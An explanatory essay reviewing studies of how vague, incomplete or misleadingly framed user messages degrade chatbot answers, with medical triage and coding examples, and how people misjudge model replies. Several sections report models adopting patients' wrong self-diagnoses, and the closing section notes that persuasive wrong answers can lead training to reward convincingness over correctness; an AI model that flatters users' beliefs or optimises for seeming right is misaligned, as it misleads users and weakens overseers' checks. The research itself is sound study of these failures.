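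Real people seldom reveal facts in such small pieces. To test whether the size of the pieces mattered, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two to eight shards. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the whole instruction, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32 with the whole instruction, 45 with two shards and 56 with eight. The researchers infer that the number of pieces makes little difference once there are at least two. That seems fair for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o continued to get worse. In the version published in 2026, they add that they chose unusually complex instructions for this test, so even half of one contained a lot of information.

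Simple remedies helped little. Warning the model that the user's request might be incomplete raised scores by about 1%. Unreliability was still around 30 points with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, set to zero.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a failure to work out what the user means, rather than to unreliable models. Adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction before the model attempts the task considerably reduced the loss in performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also believe that models have the ability but don't show it in conversation. They trained small models using the models' own answers to complete instructions, and scores on arithmetic problems in conversation rose to between 92% and 100% of those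 achieved when the models received all the facts at once. Neither result would be likely if the models lacked the ability to do the tasks.

### What newer models do

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

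Conversational voice systems have the same weakness to varying degrees. *SCB* (2026) covers four commercial systems, all of which scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower when the pieces arrived one at a time than when they arrived together. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on the original questions, at 85%, but scored only 55% in conversation. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70% on the original questions and 76.6% in conversation.

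Tests of the newest coding agents, which write and edit software over many steps, are more encouraging. *UserSWE* (2026) compares a simulated user who is always clear and correct with one whose persona changes during the conversation. On 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.688 with the first user and 0.668 with the second, while GPT-6-Astra scored 0.656 and 0.580. With so few tasks, the smaller difference could easily be noise. These figures are not directly comparable with the 33%, because both simulated users hold a conversation instead of revealing a fixed list of shards. Coding agents can also often find a missing detail by reading the code, an advantage most chatbots lack.

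### When a fact never arrives

Chen and colleagues give a precise statement of what these experiments hold constant. Let q be the complete instruction, let u₁ to u_N be the user's messages, and let I(·) be the information in a text that is relevant to the task. The comparison is fair because

I(q) = I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ … ∪ I(u_N)

Together, the messages contain exactly the same information as the instruction, but no single message contains all of it. Any difference in performance must therefore come from how the model received the facts.

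A layperson's conversation may never satisfy this equation. If the cyclist doesn't think her new chain is relevant and the model doesn't ask about it, the chain never comes up. Laban and colleagues recommend that when a conversation goes wrong, users ask the model to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation with it. This can help when facts arrived late, but it can't supply a fact the person never gave. The simulated user also states its aim in the first message, which Taylor's librarians could not count on people to do. For reasons like these, Laban and colleagues consider their test benign and expect real conversations to go worse.

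A missing fact does not always lead to a wrong answer, because the model may assume the right thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 90% of the time when it has all the facts, that 30% of people leave out an important one, and that the model's default assumption is correct for 60% of those people. If a wrong assumption always produces a wrong answer, the omission lowers accuracy by

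0.30 × 0.40 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. The whole loss falls on the 12% of people who leave out the fact and whose circumstances are unusual. In this example, none of them gets a correct answer, while the remaining 88% are as well served as if they had mentioned everything. An average accuracy of 79% would hide this completely.

### Missing facts or poor wording

Laypeople also lack the field's technical vocabulary, so their difficulties might come from their wording rather than the facts they leave out. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations on 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had taken a single programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a function should do and described the function in words. A model then wrote the code without seeing the examples. If the code failed, the student could revise the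 description and try again.

One task was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax, but the model's code failed some of the tests. The code passed after the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places. The examples had shown rounded totals, but the student had not realised they needed to tell the model to round.

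To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced one technical term at a time with alternatives that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", and had two newer Llama models write code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing students' terms with the standard ones produced no reliable improvement. Some substitutions did make results worse, especially when the new word had another meaning in programming, so the trouble in these cases came more from ambiguity than from unpolished wording. Calling a list a "set" lowered success because a set is a different type of data, and asking a function to "print" a result is different from asking it to return one.

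Experienced teachers listed the "clues" for each of 33 tasks, meaning the facts about the function that a good description would contain. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some of the successes with missing clues came from informative function names or from answers that students had copied from the examples.

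Students who kept getting the same wrong results had usually left out a clue but went on rewording what was already there. They eventually solved the task in 30% of these cases, compared with 72% when they did not get stuck. Students escaped from these loops in 44 attempts, 13 times by adding a new clue, 20 times by adding detail to an existing one, and only 7 times with trivial changes.

The evidence on clues is weaker than the evidence on wording. The teachers compiled the lists of clues partly from what successful prompts contained, so some association with success was inevitable. Students who included every clue may also have been better at describing things in general. Of the edits that led directly to success, 28% added detail to a clue that the teachers had already counted as present, so the boundary between substance and wording is not sharp. Still, the wording experiment changed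 only the words, and it rules out the simplest version of the vocabulary explanation for these tasks.

Experienced users leave things out too. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions that software developers write for chatbots and similar products. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, then measured how often models met each one. Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt omitted it. But omissions were often harmless, since in 41.1% of cases models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

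The models were good at guessing format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but they guessed just 22.9% of requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues consider omissions less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because an ordinary user needs only one satisfactory reply. That is true only if the user can tell that a reply is satisfactory. A traveller can see whether an itinerary is clear and friendly, but will not notice that it omits a visa requirement they have never heard of.

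Guesses that work today may also fail after a model update. Among unstated requirements, 5.9% showed a drop of more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim replies when the prompt didn't ask for them.

Stating every requirement can also hurt performance. Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt contained only one, but when it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best combination of requirements to include in the Llama model's prompts. The program removed about half the requirements, and the resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter and performed 3.8% better on average.

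## When the description points to the wrong problem

The cyclist who asked how to adjust her gears left out the new chain, and by asking about adjustment she also made a cable problem seem more likely. Her request contains a misleading frame, which is a description that points to the wrong problem. When a fact is merely missing, the model can still weigh the usual causes by how common they are, but a misleading frame gives it evidence for the wrong cause.

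How much that evidence should count depends on who else would make the same guess. Let C stand for a badly adjusted cable, W for worn sprockets, and f for a request for help with adjustment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives

P(C | f) / P(W | f) = [P(C) / P(W)] × [P(f | C) / P(f | W)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that cable problems cause 70% of slipping gears and worn sprockets cause the other 30%, and that 60% of cyclists with a cable problem ask about adjustment, as do 50% of those with worn sprockets. The request multiplies the odds in favour of the cable by only 1.2, so the probability of worn sprockets falls from 30% to about 26%. The request is weak evidence of the cause because cyclists who are wrong about it ask nearly as often as those who are right. A model that replies only with instructions for the cable treats the request as much stronger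 evidence than it is.

A cyclist who asks how to adjust the gears has self-diagnosed the problem by assuming a cause without checking it. People can also mislead by playing down a symptom, as when someone in severe pain mentions that a friend thinks it is nothing serious. Irrelevant details, such as a spelling mistake or dramatic phrasing, may still change the answer.

A risky plan mentioned in passing causes a different problem, because the model may answer the question and ignore the plan. For example, someone might ask how to get rid of a smell of gas and add that they are about to light the stove. Lighting the stove is dangerous, but the plan is no evidence about where the gas is coming from.

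### From suspected food poisoning to skipped insulin

Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague, minimised or wrongly framed concern and a problem a clinician can work with. Clinicians close this gap by taking a history, a step missing from tests that start with a finished vignette. In a 1975 study they cite, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

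To observe it directly, Hua's team had physicians write four cases, each opening with a short message in everyday language. Three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, responded to each case twice, first without special instructions. The second time, a short instruction told them to ask the few questions most likely to change their assessment of urgency before they gave advice. It also told them to correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The patient's messages followed a fixed script in these 24 conversations. Another 12 conversations, covering two of the cases, used a simulated patient who gave medical facts only when the model asked for them.

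In one case, the patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In the second message, they add that they have kept little down since last night and feel thirsty and tired. In the third, they mention a "sugar problem" and say they skipped their shot because they weren't eating. In the fourth, they say their breathing is "kinda weird", their belly hurts, and they are going to sleep.

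These are possible signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Most of them also fit the patient's own explanation, food poisoning, which causes vomiting and belly pain. Dehydration could account for the thirst and tiredness. Skipping the insulin may also seem sensible to someone who isn't eating.

Asking whether the patient had a long-term illness or took any regular medicine would have changed the advice, because the answer would have led to diabetes, then to insulin and the missed dose. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked this in its first reply, and one asked no questions at all. All three gave home-care advice and warning signs mainly for food poisoning or dehydration. OpenAI's model suggested toast, rice, bananas and applesauce. Once the script disclosed the skipped insulin, every model recognised possible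 ketoacidosis and recommended more urgent care.

The table gives the main counts. The counts out of 12 cover four cases with three models each, and the last row comes from the conversations with a simulated patient.

| What the researchers counted | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
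| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply in the vomiting case asked about long-term illness or medicines | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected a risky plan after the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Diabetes came up before the script disclosed it | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

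The fall from nine to zero shows that the models followed the instruction, which explicitly told them not to give home-care steps until they had asked their questions. It does not show that they asked the right questions. With the instruction, only one model's first reply to the vomiting patient asked about major medical conditions, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin.

The simulated patients provide a better test because they volunteered no medical facts. In the vomiting case, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction to ask questions first, and in none with it. In the other case, a patient with a sore calf had recently taken a long car ride, which can cause a blood clot, and the ride came up in all six conversations. Calf pain after a journey is a textbook sign of a clot, so the pain probably prompted the models to ask about travel. Vomiting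 has many more possible causes, and the instruction is too general to tell a model which to check.

The one risky plan that a model failed to correct came from a 60-year-old man with pain in his upper abdomen, which can be a sign of heart trouble. He wrote "im foing to drink and sleep". OpenAI's model interpreted "drink" as drinking water and replied that small sips were a good idea. It warned him against sleeping it off but didn't mention alcohol.

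This is a demonstration with a very small sample. Each model went through each case once per condition, so the 12 results are four cases repeated across three models. Hua's team reports no inferential statistics, which would show how easily chance could produce a difference. The team also judged the transcripts itself, without independent blinded raters. The study included no control cases in which the harmless explanation was correct, so it cannot show how often the instruction would lead to needless questions or alarm.

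When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warning signs and asked questions, even without the instruction. That patient was 25 and had a stabbing pain on breathing that might have been only a strained muscle. The patient with the calf pain, who may have had a clot, opened with "leg sore maybe pulled it", and all three models included advice for a muscle strain in their first replies. The models' caution seems to have depended on how alarming the opening message sounded. But the two cases also involve different parts of the body, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the patient's guess.

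### When advice can reasonably come first

Giving some advice before asking questions is often sensible. Most people who vomit do not have ketoacidosis, and someone who reads one reply and closes the app is better off with advice and a list of danger signs than with four unanswered questions. Hua and colleagues accept much of this. They treat early advice as a fact about the order of the conversation, and they say limited interim guidance or warnings can be reasonable. Most first replies also asked questions, and the care the models finally recommended was usually cautious with or without the instruction.

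The strongest case for this approach is a reply the team got from the consumer version of ChatGPT in July 2026. Given the same opening message about food poisoning, it suggested small sips of fluid and bland food, then listed reasons to get urgent care that day, including "significant underlying medical conditions". It ended with four questions, one about such conditions. A diabetic patient who read the whole reply and realised that phrase applied to them would have known to get help.

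Both requirements are hard for someone who is ill to meet. The warning comes near the end of a long list, after several paragraphs that treat the problem as an upset stomach. A person who thinks of diabetes as a "sugar problem" may not count it as a significant medical condition. The study didn't measure how many patients would stop reading or miss the warning, so the size of this risk is unknown.

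The frame can also limit the warnings. A list of danger signs for food poisoning helps a patient notice that it is getting worse, but may not help them notice that they have something else. A reasonable test for interim advice is whether it would be acceptable in every likely situation that fits the message. Advice to take small sips of water mostly passes. Telling someone with a sore calf to treat a muscle strain at home fails, because the delay could be dangerous if they have a clot. On this view, nine of 12 is a poor estimate of how often models fail, but the replies in the vomiting case still had a serious defect, because the models gave advice that depended on a fact they had not asked about.

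### The same facts with a different opinion attached

To isolate the effect of a frame, researchers have to vary it while keeping the facts constant. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this for self-diagnosis in *The Patient Is Always Right?*. They rewrote 1,391 medical cases in the first person and gave each complete case to nine models, which listed their five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular condition over three messages, without adding any symptoms. The condition could be the correct diagnosis, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, trouble with an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had invented.

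On average, models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the correct one. The models behind the free versions of two popular chatbots did better, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Google's Gemma-3-27B accepted an invented disease half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

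Much of the effect came from the patient's disagreement rather than the specific belief. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who argued for one. When patients argued for a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since many cases were hard and a model's first answer was often wrong. But adopting a patient's incorrect belief was always a mistake.

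A confident tone may make matters worse. According to *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt presented an outside opinion assertively. Users should therefore hedge, though hedging doesn't always work. The vomiting patient wrote "maybe" and still got advice for food poisoning.

Reassurance from other people can have a similar effect. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In about half of its responses to clear emergencies, the feature recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions, and half the versions included a misleading opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Thirty of the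 vignettes were edge cases, in which doctors considered either of two adjacent levels of urgency acceptable.

In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without the opinion and in 32 of 240 with it, a rise from 3.3% to 13.3%. The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. From the raw counts, the ratio would be

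(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette, and some vignettes were much easier to shift than others. The chance of a change rose fourfold, not 12-fold, and the wide interval leaves the strength of the effect very uncertain.

Ramaswamy and colleagues say the result occurred when family or friends minimised symptoms, but some of the opinions the researchers added were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts in the two groups combined were toward less urgent care. In 30 of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, the new advice stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant opinion can change borderline advice, but it is much weaker evidence that the advice moves in a dangerous direction.

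Where the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency, the opinion had no significant effect. Among cases that needed care within two days or sooner, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted under-triage in 20 of 112 responses without the opinion and 15 of 112 with it. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, they suggest that an opinion matters little when the medical evidence is strong. If so, an opinion is more likely to sway the model's answers to laypeople than these results indicate, because the vignettes give the symptoms and history in full. Someone who writes only that their leg is sore and that a friend thinks they pulled a muscle has given the model almost nothing to weigh against the friend's opinion.

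### The weight of the first complaint

A misleading frame often comes in the first message, and models may give that message too much weight, an error psychologists call anchoring. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, looked for it in emergency-department triage. The patient gives a chief complaint, the main reason for coming in. A nurse then asks about the patient's history, takes measurements such as heart rate, and assigns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

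The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, conversations between a nurse and a patient. They used 425 that a language model had generated from real hospital records and 50 that clinicians had written. Each model rated the urgency after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining conversation. The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using quadratic weighted kappa:

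κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases in which the correct level was i and the model chose j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because the weights are squares, mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

With the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower with conversations, and giving them more of the conversation after the chief complaint did not significantly raise their scores. Deleting up to half of the later conversation made almost no difference, but deleting the first four turns changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.21, and the change persisted as the conversation went on. Moving those turns to the end returned the final scores to normal. This suggests that the content of the complaint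 matters more than its position, although shuffling the turns also changed the scores.

Laban and colleagues found that models rely on their own early attempts at an answer. That cannot explain this result, because the models read the conversation anew for each rating and did not see their previous ratings. They also noticed at least some of the later evidence. When asked to list danger signs from the rest of the conversation, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 signs in the most urgent generated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent.

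To see what models did with the evidence, the researchers calculated the surprisal of the correct level, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. As the conversation went on, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 in the four models where they could measure it. A rise of 0.74 means the probability of the correct level fell to about half its earlier value, and a rise of 1.82 means it fell to about a sixth. Some of the rise may reflect growing confidence in the same wrong answers, because the ratings themselves did not get much worse.

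In a separate test, models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians generally waited longer and scored 0.887 or higher, while the best model scored 0.295. Some reliance on the chief complaint makes sense because the official triage rules use it with the first measurements to identify the most urgent patients. But the clinicians followed the same rules, and their scores show that the conversations contained enough information to do far better.

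The complaints in this experiment were real reasons for coming to hospital, not deliberately misleading ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about misleading frames. If later facts have so little influence on a rating, a patient who begins with a harmless explanation may find it hard to correct the model's assessment. Hua's models did change their advice when told about the skipped insulin, so a sufficiently striking fact can still have an effect.

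### Wording that should not matter

A description that offers no opinion about the cause can still mislead a model through its style. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect treatment. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the capitalisation, swapped or removed references to gender, and rewrote messages in uncertain or colourful language. Four models then answered health questions from Reddit and questions about invented cancer cases. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the person to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

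Models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted the changes they found. On average, the alterations changed advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. The figure was 7.0 points for typos and 12.9 for colourful language. Models also became about 4 points more likely to recommend self-care to people who, according to clinicians, needed more than that. After the researchers added extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female than male patients.

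In another test, which used simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average. The drop was similar for all seven alterations in that test, from typos to swapped genders. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of general brittleness and do not claim that any one change will reliably have a particular effect. The models they tested, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. A small Llama model classified the replies. It also wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so some of these may have changed more than the tone.

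These results seem to conflict with the programming experiment by Lucchetti and colleagues, in which replacing students' everyday terms with standard ones brought no reliable improvement. But that experiment changed one term at a time, while Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, changed the whole account. They had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who speaks through family, tradition and metaphor. A second check confirmed that every original fact was still present. Across 12 open models, accuracy was 9.6 points lower with the patients' voices than with the clinician's.

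One case described a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia that does not usually cause hallucinations. The clinical version included the phrase "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis. In the version rich in metaphor, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. Mentioning phantoms seems to have been enough to suggest hallucinations, even though the patient denied having them.

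The patients' versions were over twice as long as the clinician's, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, but Singh and colleagues found that neither difference explained the gap in accuracy. In 84 cases, the patient's version included the entire original vignette word for word, and models were still 6.8 points less accurate than with the clinical retelling. Missing facts can't explain the gap in those cases, although something in the added story might. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better, although the researchers saw no improvement with size within the range they tested.

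Telling models to ignore the patient's style removed only 14% of the gap. Having the model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical vignette, then answer from the vignette alone, halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. But rewriting sometimes added plausible details that the patient had never given, and it would have made the message about food poisoning clearer without uncovering the skipped insulin.

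## What people do with the answer

Even if the model learns about the skipped insulin or the cyclist's new chain and gives sound advice, the person still has to read the reply, decide whether to believe it, and act on it.

The cyclist can go wrong here in three ways. She may ignore good advice (under-reliance) and keep adjusting the cable after the model recommends replacing the cassette, because a cassette costs money and she is sure the cable is the problem. She may follow bad advice (over-reliance) and buy a new derailleur, the arm that moves the chain between sprockets, after the model wrongly identifies the old one as the cause. Or she may pick the wrong item from a reply that lists worn sprockets, a slack cable, a bent bracket and a stiff chain link.

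Urging people to trust the model more would not help someone choosing from a list, because they can believe everything on it and still choose badly. The answers in the failed ChatBench conversations were similarly a mix of correct, wrong and unclear.

### Why better questions are not enough

As before, C is the share of conversations in which the model gives the correct answer, and U is user-with-model accuracy. Let a be the share of people who end up right after a correct answer, and r the share who end up right without one. Then

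U = C × a + (1 − C) × r

Clarifying questions work mainly by raising C. Even if they raised it to 100%, U could not exceed a.

In the invented example used earlier to divide the outcome gap, 58 of the 65 people who received a correct answer used it, and 5 of the other 35 got there anyway. That makes a about 0.89 and r about 0.14. Suppose better questions raise C to 0.90, which is the model's accuracy on the written questions, while a and r stay the same. Then

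U = 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.14 ≈ 0.82

User-with-model accuracy rises from 63% to 82%, but 8 points of the outcome gap remain. All 8 now arise after the model answers, where the net loss used to be only 2 points. The loss grows because people have more good answers to ignore and fewer bad ones to correct.

Questions may also help a little with the later steps. Once the cyclist mentions the new chain, the model can shorten its list of causes, and the cyclist may realize from the question that the chain matters. How much this helps depends on the reply that follows.

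The formula is hard to apply to replies that mix right and wrong answers. If the right cause is third on a list of four and the person doesn't pick it, a lenient marker will say the model gave the correct answer and the person missed it, while a strict marker will say the model never gave it. The Fitbit experiment by Breda and colleagues used the lenient rule, so its accuracy figures count a reply as correct even if the patient still has to work out which of the listed causes is right.

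### Laypeople given finished answers

Researchers can study this stage separately by giving people an answer that someone else has already obtained. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each person read one of 27 vignettes, which real patients had written while deciding whether and where to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-assessment app Ada, and then chose again.

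The researchers had pasted each whole vignette into ChatGPT and asked how urgent the problem was. For Ada, three people entered the symptoms independently, and the researchers used the majority result. The participants typed nothing into either system, so their omissions cannot explain what happened, although the original patients may have left something out of their accounts.

| Care the case needed | Ada, before (%) | Ada, after (%) | ChatGPT, before (%) | ChatGPT, after (%) |
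|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| A doctor | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Self-care | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

Ada improved people's decisions by 11 points, while ChatGPT made no measurable difference overall. Most of the contrast comes from the cases that needed only self-care. Judging from the percentages, about 120 people in each group had such a case. With Ada, the number who correctly chose self-care rose from 16 to 45, which accounts for 29 of the 34 additional correct decisions. With ChatGPT, it fell from 20 to 10, which cancelled out eight additional correct decisions in other cases. Five of those eight were in emergency cases, but so few people had one that the improvement could be due to chance.

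Ada alone solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and people using it scored about 6 points lower. Kopka and colleagues give no such score for ChatGPT, so it is hard to say whether its users ignored good advice or followed bad advice. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. If ChatGPT did as well on these vignettes as the models in that review, its users ignored some good advice. But if it sent nearly everyone to a doctor, those who gave up on self-care were following its advice.

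The changes people made to their decisions suggest that excessive caution was at least part of the problem. In the ChatGPT group, 249 people kept their first decision, and 39 of the 50 who changed it chose more urgent care. In the Ada group, more people switched to less urgent care than to more urgent care.

The article also counts how often people accepted correct advice and resisted incorrect advice, which would settle the matter if the numbers were consistent. It reports that 170 people started out wrong and then received correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in that group started out wrong. The group sizes contain a simpler error. The preprint and the published text both give 301 people in the Ada group and 209 in the ChatGPT group, for a total of 510, but a table in the published version gives 299 for ChatGPT, for a total of 600.

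The trial took place in March 2024, so it is weak evidence about the advice a current model would give. Participants were deciding about someone else's symptoms, for a bonus of six cents. They saw ChatGPT's finished answer on a screen, so they could not ask what it meant or which suggestions mattered most. In a live conversation they could have asked, though they could also have left facts out.

### Choosing from a mixed reply

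Before the trial, the same team interviewed 24 people, who thought aloud as they used ChatGPT or Ada. Several struggled with replies that offered many possibilities. One had been fairly sure the case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Another concluded that with so many possible diagnoses, the only thing to do was see a doctor as soon as possible.

A third participant had an easier time because Ada attached numbers to its suggestions. After reading that only 4 in 100 people with these symptoms had a particular ankle fracture, this person chose the most likely condition. ChatGPT gave no such figures, and participants wanted them.

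Numbers help only if people use them for the right decision. The most likely cause is the best guess at a diagnosis, but urgency also depends on how bad the less likely causes are. If a sore calf is a strain nine times in ten and a blood clot one time in ten, the patient should assume it's probably a strain but still get the leg examined. The cyclist, by contrast, can reasonably start with the cheapest repair, since a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon.

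Seeking urgent care when confused is a fairly safe mistake for the individual, though Kopka and colleagues worry about the burden on emergency services if many people do it. The interviews cannot show how common this reaction is, because the participants were friends, relatives and wider contacts of the interviewers, and the researchers looked for themes without counting how often each came up.

### When the model is right three times in four

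Deciding whether to disagree with a model is especially hard for people who know too little to check its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people in this position. Each person got four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

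People scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing, and 71% after using the model. They would have scored 75% if they had submitted the model's direct answers.

We can estimate both kinds of mistake from the published counts. Each person had one question that the model got wrong when asked directly, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, so r is 0.375. For overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, which means they rejected roughly 100 correct answers and corrected 72 wrong ones.

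Some of the rescues took skill. In 40 of the 72, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model's replies supported the right answer during the conversation, even though its answer had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. The remaining 12 included accidental clicks and lucky guesses.

People could partly tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, but the bad ones still persuaded them. When the model's direct answer was right, talking to the model multiplied the odds that they gave that answer by about 4.5 on average, and when it was wrong, by about 2.2. Someone who began with a 50% chance of giving the model's answer would end at 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

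This partial ability was not enough, for reasons that become more serious as models improve. A person with a model does better than the model's answers alone only if the wrong answers they correct outnumber the right ones they spoil:

(1 − C) × r > C × (1 − a)

Suppose people change 5% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. To be as accurate as the model alone, they have to correct 15% of its mistakes if it is right 75% of the time, and 95% of its mistakes if it is right 95% of the time.

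This arithmetic gives every mistake the same weight. A person who rejects ten correct answers on minor matters but catches one error that would have put them in hospital has used the model well, even though their accuracy has fallen. The arithmetic also works only if the person knows how accurate the model is on questions like theirs, which ordinary users seldom do.

Recchia and colleagues also tested a remedy in which half the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each option. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but they did not improve on their first answers by significantly more than the others did. The arguments did seem to help on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

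### Checking a model's work

The same weakness affects the people who train and evaluate models. Developers use human judgements to decide which replies to reward, but as models take on harder work, the judges increasingly know less than the model. If judges accept a wrong answer because it is convincing, training can reward the model for being convincing. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways for a weaker judge to check a stronger model reliably.

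In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The people who did well may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

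In a second experiment, the team gave judges more time and better tools. They paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help, so the result doesn't show whether better guidance would improve scores.

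Doing research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a person verifies may seem to support the conclusion. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would require showing different people opposite answers to the same question and comparing what they found.

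Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, as good as the others, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is tiny and the study did not assign people to it at random, but the pattern is what we would expect if a model's answer pulls everyone's accuracy towards the model's, helping people who are weak at research and holding back those who are strong.

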